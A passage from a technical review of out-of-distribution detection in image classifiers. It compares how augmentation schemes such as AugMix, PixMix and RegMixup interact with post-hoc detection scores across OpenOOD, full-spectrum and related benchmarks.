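Three of these groups tested overlapping schemes with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. The table shows the average difference in AUROC between each scheme and the same group's plain network. The figures for Pinto and colleagues are their WideResNet results, including a CutMix run from their appendix.

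| Scheme | Yun and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues (PixMix) | Pinto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | −18.6 | −3.4 | – |
| Mixup | −38.0 | −6.0 | −1.4 |
| CutMix | +7.1 | −3.3 | +1.2 |
| AugMix | – | +7.2 | −1.1 |

CutMix does best in its inventors' own experiments. AugMix does well in the PixMix paper, whose first author also led the AugMix work, but slightly worse than plain training in the RegMixup paper. Differences in networks, training lengths, scores and OOD sets could explain these results, as could an inventor's knowledge of the settings under which a scheme works. In RegMixup, Pinto and colleagues report that they could not train AugMix to a competitive accuracy on a ResNet-50 with CIFAR images, even with the recipes from the AugMix paper, so they left those entries blank. PixMix also dropped AugMix's consistency loss, whereas RegMixup followed the original procedure,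 so their AugMix figures describe different methods.

Training recipes can also differ in smaller ways. In the PixMix experiments on CIFAR, the mixup network used a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.0001, while every other network used 0.0005. The mixup network's worse results therefore combine the effects of mixup and the lighter penalty. Inventors' tables can show that a scheme can help under some conditions, but they are weak evidence for ranking schemes against each other. This is partly why benchmarks with a common protocol, such as OpenOOD, exist.

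### Two opposite findings on mixup

Thulasidasan and colleagues reported that mixup improves detection. Three years later, Pinto and colleagues explicitly contradicted that finding, and the results from Yun's group and the PixMix paper agree with Pinto's.

| | Thulasidasan and colleagues | Pinto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes | STL-10 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K |
| Network | VGG-16 | WideResNet-28-10, ResNet-50 |
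| Mixup's $\alpha$ | 0.4 | 0.3 (0.1 on ImageNet) |
| Score for mixup | Softmax confidence | Entropy |
| OOD images | Unseen ImageNet classes, Gaussian noise | CIFAR, SVHN, Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet-O |
| Result for mixup | 80.57 → 83.28 on photographs, 73.28 → 95.93 on noise | Lower than plain in 12 of 13 comparisons, by up to 8.5 points |

STL-10 is a set of ten object classes with larger images than CIFAR but only 5,000 labelled training images, a tenth of what either CIFAR set has. (The caption of the table by Thulasidasan and colleagues calls the unknown images Tiny ImageNet, while their text says ImageNet.)

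The disagreement probably comes from the data, the network or the OOD images, but no experiment here varied them one at a time. Blending strength can't explain it, since 0.4 and 0.3 are nearly the same, and neither can weight decay, since both groups used 0.0005 on the small data sets. The score differs, but entropy and softmax confidence usually rank images similarly. The small training set may be the cause, because a plain network overfits 5,000 images more easily than 50,000, which leaves a strong regulariser more to correct. This is a guess, though, and the improvement on photographs was only 2.7 points, on one data set with one network and no reported spread.

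The noise result deserves less weight, although it looks more impressive. Mixup lowered AUROC on Gaussian noise by 67 points in the tests by Yun and colleagues, but raised it by nearly 23 in those by Thulasidasan and colleagues. Noise images are so unlike any training photograph that the training data hardly constrain a network's output on them, and small differences in training can push that output either way.

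Pinto and colleagues explain the conflict this way: a mixup network is less confident on unknown images, as Thulasidasan and colleagues had shown, but if it is also less confident on known images, it may separate the two groups no better than before, or worse. This fits Pinto's entropy measurements on CIFAR-10 but doesn't explain why the order improved on STL-10.

The temperature scaling result in the table by Thulasidasan and colleagues gives some reason for caution about the table as a whole. Temperature scaling divides all of a trained network's logits by a constant to make its confidence more realistic. On photographs its AUROC was 56.2%, against 80.57% for the same network without scaling. They attribute the fall to lower confidence on known and unknown images alike. But dividing the logits can lower AUROC only by reordering some MSP scores, and a 24-point loss from reordering would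 be surprisingly large. This suggests that some detail of the set-up affected the results in ways the paper does not describe.

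## Benchmark tables that cross augmentations with scores

A shared benchmark can train the same network with each augmentation scheme for the same time and test on the same out-of-distribution images. The best-known table that also compares several scores for each trained network comes from OpenOOD v1.5, which combines six augmentations with up to three scores.

### The first OpenOOD benchmark

The first version of *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 methods and called data augmentation the most effective type. The table gives its AUROC figures for a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets. The paper doesn't name the score used for the augmented networks, but it was probably MSP, which is also the score in the "Plain" row.

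| Training | CIFAR-10 near-OOD | CIFAR-10 far-OOD | CIFAR-100 near-OOD | CIFAR-100 far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.9 | 89.6 | 80.1 | 77.6 |
| Mixup | 85.3 | 86.4 | 80.5 | 78.6 |
| CutMix | 87.8 | 90.2 | 80.7 | 79.2 |
| PixMix | 93.1 | 95.7 | 79.6 | 85.5 |

The claim rests mostly on PixMix. It scored 93.1% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, the best of any method and 6.2 points above plain training, but on CIFAR-100 near-OOD it was half a point below plain training. CutMix gained between 0.6 and 1.6 points. Mixup lost on CIFAR-10 and gained a point or less on CIFAR-100.

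Yang and colleagues trained each network only once and named this as a weakness of the benchmark. The later version, in which Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs, shows how much this can matter. They measured 88.03% for plain training with MSP on the CIFAR-10 near-OOD group, with a standard deviation of 0.25, whereas the single run of 2022 had given 86.9% on almost the same images. The baseline therefore changed by 1.1 points between versions, which is more than CutMix's gain on that group but far less than PixMix's.

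Post-hoc scores also did well in 2022, with the KNN score reaching 90.5% on the plain CIFAR-10 network without retraining. Yang and colleagues said that combining trained networks with post-hoc scores could raise performance further, but they didn't test this. They also lacked the computing power to train augmented networks on ImageNet.

### AugMix under three scores

Zhang and colleagues tested augmentations combined with post-hoc scores on ImageNet. They used five schemes that keep the label (StyleAugment, RandAugment, AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix) and one that mixes labels (RegMixup). They scored each network with MSP and ASH on ImageNet-200, and with MSP, ReAct and ASH on ImageNet-1K. They concluded that the effects of augmentation and post-hoc scoring are "complementary", and that strong scores increase the gain from augmentation.

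Their example is AugMix on ImageNet-1K near-OOD. The last column below gives the share of wrongly ordered pairs of known and unknown images that AugMix corrects.

| Score | Plain | AugMix | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 77.49 | +1.47 | 6.1% |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 79.94 | +2.56 | 11.3% |
| ASH | 78.17 | 82.16 | +3.99 | 18.3% |

Augmentation helps more with stronger scores, whether the gain is measured in points or errors. Over the plain network with MSP, AugMix alone adds 1.47 points and ASH alone adds 2.15, but together they add 6.14, more than their sum of 3.62. ASH therefore adds 4.67 points on the AugMix network, more than twice what it adds on the plain one. The combined 82.16% was the best ImageNet-1K near-OOD result in the benchmark.

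The same networks show a different pattern on the far-OOD group, where AugMix gained 1.44 points under MSP, 0.03 under ReAct and 0.31 under ASH. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, since plain training with ASH already reaches 95.74%. As a share of the remaining errors, the gain under ASH (7.3%) is not far below the gain under MSP (9.7%). But AugMix removed only 0.5% of the errors under ReAct, which left more room for improvement than ASH.

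### The gain in every cell

Zhang and colleagues published AUROC values but calculated the gains only for AugMix. Each entry in the two tables below is an augmented network's AUROC minus the plain network's AUROC under the same score. The first table covers ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50.

| Scheme | Near, MSP | Near, ReAct | Near, ASH | Far, MSP | Far, ReAct | Far, ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
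| StyleAugment | −0.24 | −0.68 | +0.04 | +0.50 | −1.79 | −0.84 |
| RandAugment | +0.58 | +0.92 | +1.64 | +0.04 | −0.17 | −0.73 |
| AugMix | +1.47 | +2.56 | +3.99 | +1.44 | +0.03 | +0.31 |
| DeepAugment | +0.65 | +1.05 | +0.97 | +1.03 | −1.55 | −1.84 |
| PixMix | +0.84 | +1.74 | +0.75 | +0.40 | −2.08 | −3.57 |
| RegMixup | +1.02 | +0.30 | +0.28 | +1.08 | −1.22 | −0.39 |

On near-OOD, 16 of the 18 gains are positive, which supports the claim that augmentation helps. The evidence for amplification is weaker, because much of the rise in average gain, from 0.72 points under MSP to 1.28 under ASH, comes from AugMix. Without AugMix, the average rises from 0.57 to 0.74. By the definition of stacking, RandAugment, AugMix and DeepAugment stack with both ReAct and ASH. PixMix stacks with ReAct but only partially with ASH, and RegMixup stacks only partially with each.

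On far-OOD data, every scheme raised AUROC under MSP, and every scheme except AugMix lowered it under both ReAct and ASH. No scheme's gain added fully to that of either score. A ceiling on AUROC could explain smaller gains but not negative ones, so these are real losses of separation. The largest was for PixMix with ASH, where AUROC fell from 95.74% to 92.17%, which means the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose 84%, from 4.26% to 7.83%.

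Someone who compared networks using only MSP would therefore choose an augmented network for far-OOD detection, but if they then switched to ASH, they would usually do worse than with the plain network.

StyleAugment does worst overall. It lowered near-OOD AUROC under MSP and ReAct and reduced classification accuracy from 76.18% to 74.68%. A later paper, *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025), still counts StyleAugment among the effective schemes, along with RandAugment and AugMix, and describes augmentation as the most effective way to improve detection.

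The second table covers ImageNet-200 with a ResNet-18.

| Scheme | Near, MSP | Near, ASH | Far, MSP | Far, ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleAugment | −2.35 | −1.73 | −1.69 | −0.20 |
| RandAugment | −0.17 | −0.82 | +0.21 | +0.63 |
| AugMix | +0.15 | +0.49 | +0.55 | +0.76 |
| DeepAugment | −1.95 | −1.77 | −1.34 | −0.06 |
| PixMix | −1.19 | −1.02 | +0.10 | +1.11 |
| RegMixup | +0.79 | −3.00 | +0.68 | −1.16 |

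Here only 3 of the 12 near-OOD gains are positive, and AugMix is the only scheme that gained in every column. ASH is also weaker than MSP on near-OOD in this benchmark, with 82.38% against 83.34% on the plain network. Among the plain and augmented networks, the best near-OOD result on ImageNet-200 is RegMixup with MSP, at 84.13%.

The RegMixup network's results change most with the choice of score. Among the six schemes, it ranks first under MSP and last under ASH, in both the near and the far group. Switching from MSP to ASH lowers the plain network's near-OOD result by about one point and the RegMixup network's by 4.75 points. This resembles what Pinto and colleagues saw with mixup under an energy-like score. However, the table includes no other label-mixing scheme, so it can't show whether mixup and CutMix would behave the same way.

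Under MSP, the six schemes rank in the same order by accuracy and by AUROC, for both near-OOD and far-OOD. RegMixup has the highest accuracy (87.25%), followed by AugMix, RandAugment, PixMix, DeepAugment and StyleAugment (83.41%). A scheme's effect on detection under MSP may therefore largely reflect whether it improved the classifier here. The order changes under ASH, mainly because RegMixup drops to the bottom and PixMix moves up.

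PixMix with ASH gained 1.11 points on ImageNet-200 far-OOD and lost 3.57 on ImageNet-1K far-OOD. Both benchmarks use the same three sets of unknown images, so the reversal must come from differences in the known classes, the network or the training. Zhang and colleagues changed all three at once, so their table doesn't separate their effects. It does show that a result about combining augmentation with post-hoc scoring on one benchmark may not hold on a closely related one.

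Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of augmentation to networks relying more on meaningful features and less on accidental ones. Their tables don't test this hypothesis, which would also have to explain the far-OOD losses.

### Run-to-run variation, downloaded networks and tuning

Since each ImageNet-1K result comes from a single network, nobody can read the run-to-run variation off the table. The spread of the plain ImageNet-200 network over three runs gives a rough idea of its size:

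| Score on plain ImageNet-200 network | Standard deviation, near-OOD | Standard deviation, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| ASH | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| ReAct | 0.98 | 0.56 |

If ImageNet-1K networks vary about as much, AugMix's 3.99-point gain under ASH and PixMix's 3.57-point loss are far too large to be chance, but AugMix's 0.31-point far-OOD gain under ASH could be chance. Under ReAct, even gains of about one point, such as those of RandAugment and DeepAugment on near-OOD, are doubtful.

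The 18 near-OOD cells on ImageNet-1K are also not independent, because they come from six augmented networks, each scored three ways and compared with the same plain network. If that network happened to be a weak baseline, all the gains under a given score would be too high by the same amount.

There is reason to suspect this because the networks were not trained equally. The plain ResNet-50 is the older of the two versions in the torchvision library. Zhang and colleagues used the networks published by each augmentation's inventors where they existed, and otherwise fine-tuned the plain ResNet-50 for 30 epochs (passes through the training images) at a low learning rate. According to the OpenOOD (2022) code repository, the ImageNet-1K augmentation networks, such as AugMix and PixMix, are the official ones.

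*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a comparison on the same benchmark in which the plain network was trained for 90 epochs, AugMix for 180 and RegMixup for 90 plus 30. AugMix's gain is therefore the combined effect of augmentation and twice as many epochs. Training length can also vary within a scheme, as in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a survey of trained networks that lists one PixMix network trained for 90 epochs and another for 180.

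RegMixup's results may differ so much between the benchmarks because the training procedures differed. On ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained with RegMixup from the start, and the network lost 3.00 near-OOD points under ASH. On ImageNet-1K, they trained a plain network for 90 epochs and then fine-tuned it with RegMixup for 30, and it gained 0.28 points. The short fine-tuning may have left the network's features close to those of the plain one.

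The columns also differ in how much tuning they need. MSP needs none, while ReAct needs a clipping level and ASH needs a pruning percentage. OpenOOD's software can pick these settings by trying several values and keeping the one with the best AUROC on a validation set that includes OOD images. For ImageNet, those OOD images share no categories with the test images, but all 1,763 were held out from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the three far-OOD test sets.

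This procedure is more realistic than tuning on the test images, but it favours far-OOD detection over near-OOD. It probably doesn't explain the augmented networks' far-OOD losses, since tuning on similar images should have helped there. It may explain some of ASH's weakness on ImageNet-200 near-OOD, where the best pruning percentage could differ from the best one for OpenImage-O.

The table also has no column for plain energy, the maximum logit, KNN or the Mahalanobis score, so it can't show whether the gains from augmentation add to those from distance scores.

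### SCALE and ten extra epochs

Xu and colleagues tested AugMix and RegMixup with a stronger score, SCALE, which they derived by running the two steps of ASH-S, pruning and rescaling, separately. As the pruning share rose to 85%, pruning alone steadily lowered AUROC, and rescaling alone raised it. SCALE therefore omits pruning and multiplies every feature by the ASH-S factor, $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all features divided by the sum of those above the $p$-th percentile.

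With $p = 85$, the denominator covers the strongest 15% of features. If an image's activation were spread almost evenly, those features would hold little more than 15% of the total and $r$ would be close to 6.7. If a few features held 90%, $r$ would be about 1.1. Known images tend to have more even activations, so they get a larger factor and a higher energy score. All of an image's features grow by the same factor, so the largest logit normally stays the largest and classification accuracy doesn't change.

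On the plain ImageNet-1K network, SCALE reached 81.36% on near-OOD and 96.53% on far-OOD. ASH-S reached 79.63% and 96.47%, higher than the 78.17% and 95.74% that Zhang and colleagues list for "ASH" on the same downloaded network. Zhang and colleagues probably used a different variant or setting, so part of AugMix's 3.99-point gain may depend on a weaker version of ASH.

Xu and colleagues then applied SCALE to networks with different training:

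| Training | Epochs | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90 | 81.36 | 96.53 | 76.13 |
| Plain, trained longer | 90 + 10 | 82.67 | 96.24 | 76.84 |
| RegMixup | 90 + 30 | 80.85 | 95.94 | 76.88 |
| AugMix | 180 | 83.55 | 95.99 | 77.64 |
| ISH | 90 + 10 | 84.01 | 96.79 | 76.74 |

Under SCALE, AugMix gained 2.19 points on near-OOD, about half its gain under ASH but more than its 1.47 under MSP, so its benefit adds to SCALE's there. On far-OOD it fell 0.54 points below plain training, although it was the one scheme that had kept a small far-OOD gain under ReAct and ASH. RegMixup lost about half a point on both groups. Its near-OOD gain falls as the score gets stronger, from 1.02 under MSP to 0.30 under ReAct, 0.28 under ASH and −0.51 under SCALE.

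In the second row, ten extra epochs without any new augmentation raised near-OOD AUROC by 1.31 points, which is 60% of AugMix's gain, and lowered far-OOD AUROC by 0.29. Most of the augmentations also raised near-OOD AUROC and lowered far-OOD AUROC under ReAct and ASH. Some of the near-OOD gains and far-OOD losses on ImageNet-1K may therefore come from longer training rather than the altered images.

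This result comes from one network and one score, and the extra epochs used different settings from the original training. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned ISH at a low learning rate and with a much smaller weight decay than usual, and they presumably did the same for the longer-trained plain network. They found that the smaller weight decay itself helped detection. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues compare AugMix with a plain network trained for 180 epochs, which would settle the matter.

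ISH, proposed by Xu and colleagues, changes the training without augmentation. It fine-tunes the plain network and, when updating the last layer, gives more weight to training images with a large SCALE factor. Its near-OOD result is 0.46 points above AugMix's, with no reported spread. That gap is too small to rank the two methods, but ISH needed only ten extra epochs and also improved on the plain network on far-OOD.

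### Newer combinations

OpenOOD's public leaderboard, introduced in *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), ranks methods and their combinations on six benchmarks. Newer papers also quote results for combinations. For example, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which proposes a detector built on the image-and-text model CLIP, lists PixMix with the KNN score at 93.10% near-OOD and 95.94% far-OOD on CIFAR-10.

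A rough comparison suggests that the gains from PixMix and KNN add only partially. Zhang and colleagues measured 90.64% near-OOD for KNN on plainly trained networks, so PixMix's gain under KNN is about 2.5 points. Its gain in the 2022 benchmark, probably under MSP, was 6.2 points. Both PixMix results round to 93.1%, so KNN added nothing on near-OOD to a network trained with PixMix, although it adds 2.6 points to a plainly trained one. These figures come from different versions of the benchmark and possibly from different networks, so they are only indicative.

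*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent test of augmentations combined with scores. They tested mixup, RegMixup, AugMix, PixMix and CutMix with nine scores, but used a metric other than AUROC. They argue that a useful system should reject both unknown images and known images that it is about to misclassify. They therefore use one score to detect unknown images and MSP to catch mistakes, each with its own threshold, and the system accepts an image only if it passes both.

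Their main metric, DS-F1, combines two quantities. Precision is the share of accepted images that are known and correctly classified. Recall is the number of those images divided by the number of all known images. DS-F1 is the best balance that any pair of thresholds achieves:

$$\text{DS-F1} = \max_{\tau_{\text{OOD}},\,\tau_{\text{ID}}} \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

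Suppose a test contains ten known images and five unknown ones, and the system accepts eight. Six of these are known and correctly classified, one is known but misclassified, and one is unknown. Precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10, and their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 66.7%.

Two properties of DS-F1 affect the comparison. First, a bad detection score can't pull DS-F1 below the result for MSP alone, because the system can set that score's threshold low enough for everything to pass. DS-F1 can therefore show that a score stops helping after augmentation, but not that it does damage, as ASH did to RegMixup. Second, DS-F1 depends directly on classification accuracy. In an example from Li and colleagues, with MNIST digits as the unknown images, CutMix had a higher AUROC than plain training but a lower DS-F1.

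On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 was trained three times per scheme, for 200 epochs instead of OpenOOD's 100 and with ten times the weight decay. The table gives the far-OOD DS-F1 with MSP alone and the points added by using ReAct or KNN as the second score.

| Training | MSP alone | Added by ReAct | Added by KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.03 | +1.41 | +1.23 |
| AugMix | 58.82 | +1.37 | +0.44 |
| PixMix | 57.06 | +1.77 | +1.19 |
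| Mixup | 58.02 | +0.01 | +1.70 |
| CutMix | 55.59 | −0.01 | +4.24 |
| RegMixup | 55.08 | +0.75 | +3.14 |

ReAct helps about as much after AugMix or PixMix as after plain training. It adds nothing after mixup or CutMix, and about half as much after RegMixup as after plain training. KNN adds most to the CutMix and RegMixup networks. Whether an augmentation's gains add to those of a post-hoc score seems to depend on both the kind of augmentation and the kind of score. A network trained with mixed labels can still hold information that separates known from unknown images, in a form that KNN, unlike ReAct, can use.

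Whether CutMix beats plain training depends on the score. It is 1.44 points worse with MSP alone and 1.57 points better when KNN is added. With KNN, CutMix has the highest far-OOD result of the six networks, and with ReAct it has the lowest. On near-OOD data, none of the nine scores added more than 0.6 points to any network, so differences between the schemes there mostly reflect accuracy and the quality of MSP.

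Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet-1K with DINOv3, a large vision transformer pretrained without labels, which they fine-tuned for 20 epochs. AugMix improved DS-F1 by 0.39 to 1.05 points under all nine scores, on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. The three label-mixing schemes all did worse than plain fine-tuning under MSP and ReAct, by up to 0.86 points. These differences are small, and only the CIFAR-100 experiments were run more than once. The learning rate was also very low, so the augmentations could do little to change a network that had already learned most of its features.

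## Tests that also include altered images of known classes

Standard benchmarks take their known test images from the same collection as the training images, so they don't test how a detector handles a blurred photograph or a cartoon of a dog. A detector should accept both, since they still show a dog. Full-spectrum detection adds such images to the test as known examples. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) introduced it in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* because earlier benchmarks either left altered images out or counted them as OOD. They distinguish covariate shift, a change in appearance that leaves the class the same, from semantic shift, a change to an unknown class. A full-spectrum detector should flag semantic shift while tolerating covariate shift.

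Zhang and colleagues built full-spectrum versions of their ImageNet benchmarks. They kept the OOD sets and added three sets of altered images to the known ones:

- ImageNet-C contains photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five severities. The benchmark uses a random sample of 10,000.
- ImageNet-R shows 200 of the ImageNet classes in other styles, such as illustrations and sculptures.
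- ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs, which its makers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

They argue that a person sorting animals would never call a blurred dog an unknown object. Systems also usually withhold their predictions for rejected images, so rejecting altered images wastes any ability the classifier has to recognise them.

### How much detectors lose

Most detectors lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. On the plain network, MSP fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, SHE from 73.78% to 61.21% and GradNorm from 72.96% to 62.70%. The smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%, was for MOS, a training method that sorts images into broad groups and then into classes.

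The result for the altered images alone is worse than these figures suggest. AUROC is a share of pairs, so the full-spectrum figure is a weighted average of the AUROC for ordinary images and the AUROC for altered ones. The test has 45,000 ordinary images and 50,000 altered ones (10,000 from ImageNet-C, 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2). For MSP on the plain network, the altered images must therefore have an AUROC of

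$$\frac{60.79 - 0.474 \times 76.02}{0.526} \approx 47.1\%$$

An altered image of a known class scored higher than a near-OOD image slightly less than half the time, which is worse than chance.

One reason is that detector scores depend strongly on an image's appearance. Yang, Zhou and Liu trained a network on the handwritten digits of MNIST. MSP had an AUROC of 98.77% against far-OOD images, but this fell to 54.93% when they added house numbers and a second set of handwritten digits as altered images of known classes. They also built a score from only the means and standard deviations of the first layer's activations, which capture an image's style but hardly any of its content. Without the altered images, this score reached 99.96% on far-OOD, better than any of the established detectors.

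Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found the same tendency on larger photographs. They hand-picked 31,807 images of 637 unknown classes from the parent collection of ImageNet-1K, so that the images differed from the training set in class but not in style. They compared these with ImageNet-R images that were equally far from the training set, as measured by a separate network. Recent scores such as energy and ReAct flagged the restyled known classes more readily than the new classes. In one example, zooming an ostrich photograph left the network's prediction unchanged, but the image's rank among the ImageNet-OOD scores fell by 39.6% under ReAct.

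Models trained on images and text together have the same weakness. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC more than 20% lower when the known images come from ImageNet-C instead of ImageNet-1K. Methods that adapt such a model with a few labelled examples also lost more performance on restyled images than methods that used no examples. More varied training data might reduce a model's dependence on appearance, if narrow data are part of what causes it.

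Augmentation can be expected to help a lot on these tests, especially AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix, which were designed with altered images in mind. The gain depends on how much the training also raises the scores of unknown classes. Suppose a detector that knows dogs but not cars gives a clear dog a score of 10, a blurred dog 5 and a car 7. Training on distorted dogs might raise the blurred dog to 8, above the car. But if it also raises the car to 9, the blurred dog still ranks below it.

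### Gains from augmentation

Zhang and colleagues tested the six augmentation schemes from their standard ImageNet-1K table, this time with MSP, GradNorm and SHE. The table below gives each scheme's gains in full-spectrum AUROC.

| Scheme | Near, MSP | Near, GradNorm | Near, SHE | Far, MSP | Far, GradNorm | Far, SHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleAugment | +1.30 | +2.57 | +5.43 | +2.05 | −1.87 | −0.40 |
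| RandAugment | +0.57 | +0.57 | +3.20 | −0.25 | −7.41 | −6.36 |
| AugMix | +2.35 | +4.40 | +8.45 | +2.30 | −2.20 | +0.02 |
| DeepAugment | +2.72 | +2.96 | +7.06 | +3.08 | −7.22 | −4.19 |
| PixMix | +1.72 | −1.63 | +3.81 | +1.15 | −13.49 | −6.01 |
| RegMixup | +0.53 | −0.84 | +3.50 | +0.55 | −3.51 | −1.81 |

All six schemes raise near-OOD AUROC when combined with SHE, by an average of 5.2 points, compared with 1.5 points under MSP. SHE is barely better than MSP on the plain network (61.21% against 60.79%) but leads by 6.5 points on the AugMix network. AugMix with SHE reaches 69.66%, the best full-spectrum near-OOD result in the benchmark. GradNorm gives mixed results, with PixMix and RegMixup both lowering AUROC.

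Five of the six augmentation schemes improved far-OOD detection with MSP. With GradNorm and SHE, 11 of the 12 results got worse, and the other improved by 0.02 points. The best far-OOD AUROC in the table, 83.49%, comes from the plain network with GradNorm, which beats MSP on that network by 11 points. Training with PixMix lowers GradNorm's AUROC to 70.0%, 3.5 points below MSP on the same network.

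The larger losses are very unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard deviation across training runs on standard ImageNet-200 far-OOD was only 0.87 points for GradNorm and 0.61 for SHE.

The table has no column for ASH, which did best on the plain network in the standard test. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared several scores that modify activations, and ASH-S came first on the full-spectrum versions of both ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. That comparison didn't include augmented networks, so it is unclear whether augmentation would improve detection with the strongest of these scores.

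### Where the near-OOD gains come from

MSP is the only score that Zhang and colleagues used in both the standard and the full-spectrum table, so its weighted average can be split to show how much each scheme gained on ordinary and on altered known images.

| Scheme | Gain on ordinary images | Gain on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| StyleAugment | −0.2 | +2.7 |
| RandAugment | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| AugMix | +1.5 | +3.1 |
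| DeepAugment | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| PixMix | +0.8 | +2.5 |
| RegMixup | +1.0 | +0.1 |

The schemes meant to make networks less sensitive to appearance helped most on altered images. RandAugment, which its inventors tuned for ordinary accuracy, and RegMixup did not. StyleAugment looked harmful on the standard near-OOD test but helped with the kind of image it was made for. The improvement starts from a very low base, however. Even the DeepAugment network, scored with MSP, ranks an altered known image above a near-OOD image only about 52% of the time.

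### The unexplained far-OOD losses

Zhang and colleagues note that augmentation does not clearly help on full-spectrum far-OOD and leave the reasons to future study. The work of Yang, Zhou and Liu suggests that one reason may be that detectors recognise far-OOD images largely by their unusual appearance, so a network that has learned to disregard appearance has less information for detecting them. They gave a similar reason why their own score, which cancels out style, sometimes did worse than older scores on far-OOD images.

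This explanation doesn't fit the table well, though. Yang, Zhou and Liu thought that output-based scores such as MSP were the ones that relied on appearance, yet MSP is the score under which most schemes gained. The explanation also doesn't account for why StyleAugment, which changes style most directly, lost only 1.87 points under GradNorm while PixMix lost 13.49. The losses seem to depend on which information from the network each score uses, as well as on how much the network ignores appearance.

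### Whether robustness conflicts with rejection

Some researchers argue that a network can't easily be good at both tasks. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, call this the "sensitive-robust dilemma". They studied outlier training, which shows the network extra images of unknown classes and penalises it for being confident about them. For detectors based on softmax confidence, they proved a lower bound on the classification loss for altered images:

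$$\text{loss on altered images} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} - \log K\big]^{1/2} - 2d$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is the cross-entropy between the network's output on an unknown image and a uniform distribution. Its minimum is $\log K$, which it reaches when the network gives all $K$ classes the same probability. The number $d$ measures how differently networks of a given type can behave on altered known images and on unknown ones, and $C$ is a constant. As the network becomes less certain about unknown images, the middle term shrinks towards zero and the minimum loss on altered images rises. If $d$ is large, the bound is too weak to be informative. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that $d$ is limited in practice, because unknown images are so varied that some resemble altered known ones.

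Conversely, the inequality implies that if $d$ is small, a network with a low loss on altered images must keep some confidence on unknown images, which could be a drawback of augmentation. But the theorem limits absolute confidence, and a high AUROC only requires the network to be more confident about known images, such as dogs, than about unknown ones, such as cars, even if it is fairly confident about both.

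Zhang, Feng and colleagues show the conflict between detecting unknown classes and classifying altered images on CIFAR-10, using Gaussian noise as the alteration. Raising the weight of an energy-based penalty from 0 to 0.1 cut FPR95 from 20.57% to 6.11% but raised the error rate on noisy images from 9.55% to 24.38%. At the smallest non-zero weight, however, FPR95 fell to 14.69% and the error rate stayed at 9.46%, so detection improved without loss of accuracy on noisy images. On ImageNet-200, five existing methods of this kind changed accuracy on noisy images by at most 1.5 points, though none raised AUROC by much more than two points. The researchers propose a training method that raises a separate measure of uncertainty while holding the entropy of the output steady. On CIFAR-10, it cut FPR95 from 41.96% to 5.89% and maintained accuracy on noisy images. The conflict therefore depends on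 the training method, but none of these experiments varied augmentation.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, varied the augmentation in a related task, labelling every pixel of a street scene. They tested their networks on scenes with both new conditions and unknown objects. The table compares the plain network with one trained with colour changes, blur and similar rule-based augmentations. The measure mIoU is the average overlap between the predicted and true areas of each known class, and higher is better.

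| Test set | Training | mIoU, known classes | FPR95, unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC-POC (real scenes in bad weather or at night, with generated objects) | Plain | 46.89 | 55.50 |
| | Augmented | 48.60 | 72.79 |
| MUAD (synthetic driving scenes) | Plain | 29.47 | 72.78 |
| | Augmented | 29.42 | 81.08 |

Augmentation made the network worse at detecting unknown objects on both sets and improved its handling of known classes on only one. Gao and colleagues found that training only for new conditions tends to lower the network's uncertainty about both unfamiliar conditions and unfamiliar objects, as in the toy example when the car's score rises along with the blurred dog's. Gao and colleagues trained the augmented network themselves but used published weights for most of the others in their comparison, so training differences may explain part of the gap.

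The loss did not persist when the network was also trained on outliers as examples of what to reject. The augmented network's FPR95 on ACDC-POC was then 1.30%, and its mIoU was 46.76, almost the same as the plain network's. Gao and colleagues got the best balance, an FPR95 of 1.01% and an mIoU of 54.12, by generating training scenes that contained both new objects and new conditions. Augmentation that only alters known images provides no examples of what to reject. These tests don't combine augmentation with several post-hoc scores, so they are evidence about the harm augmentation can do, but not direct evidence about whether its gains add to those of post-hoc scoring.

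### Which alterations a benchmark should count

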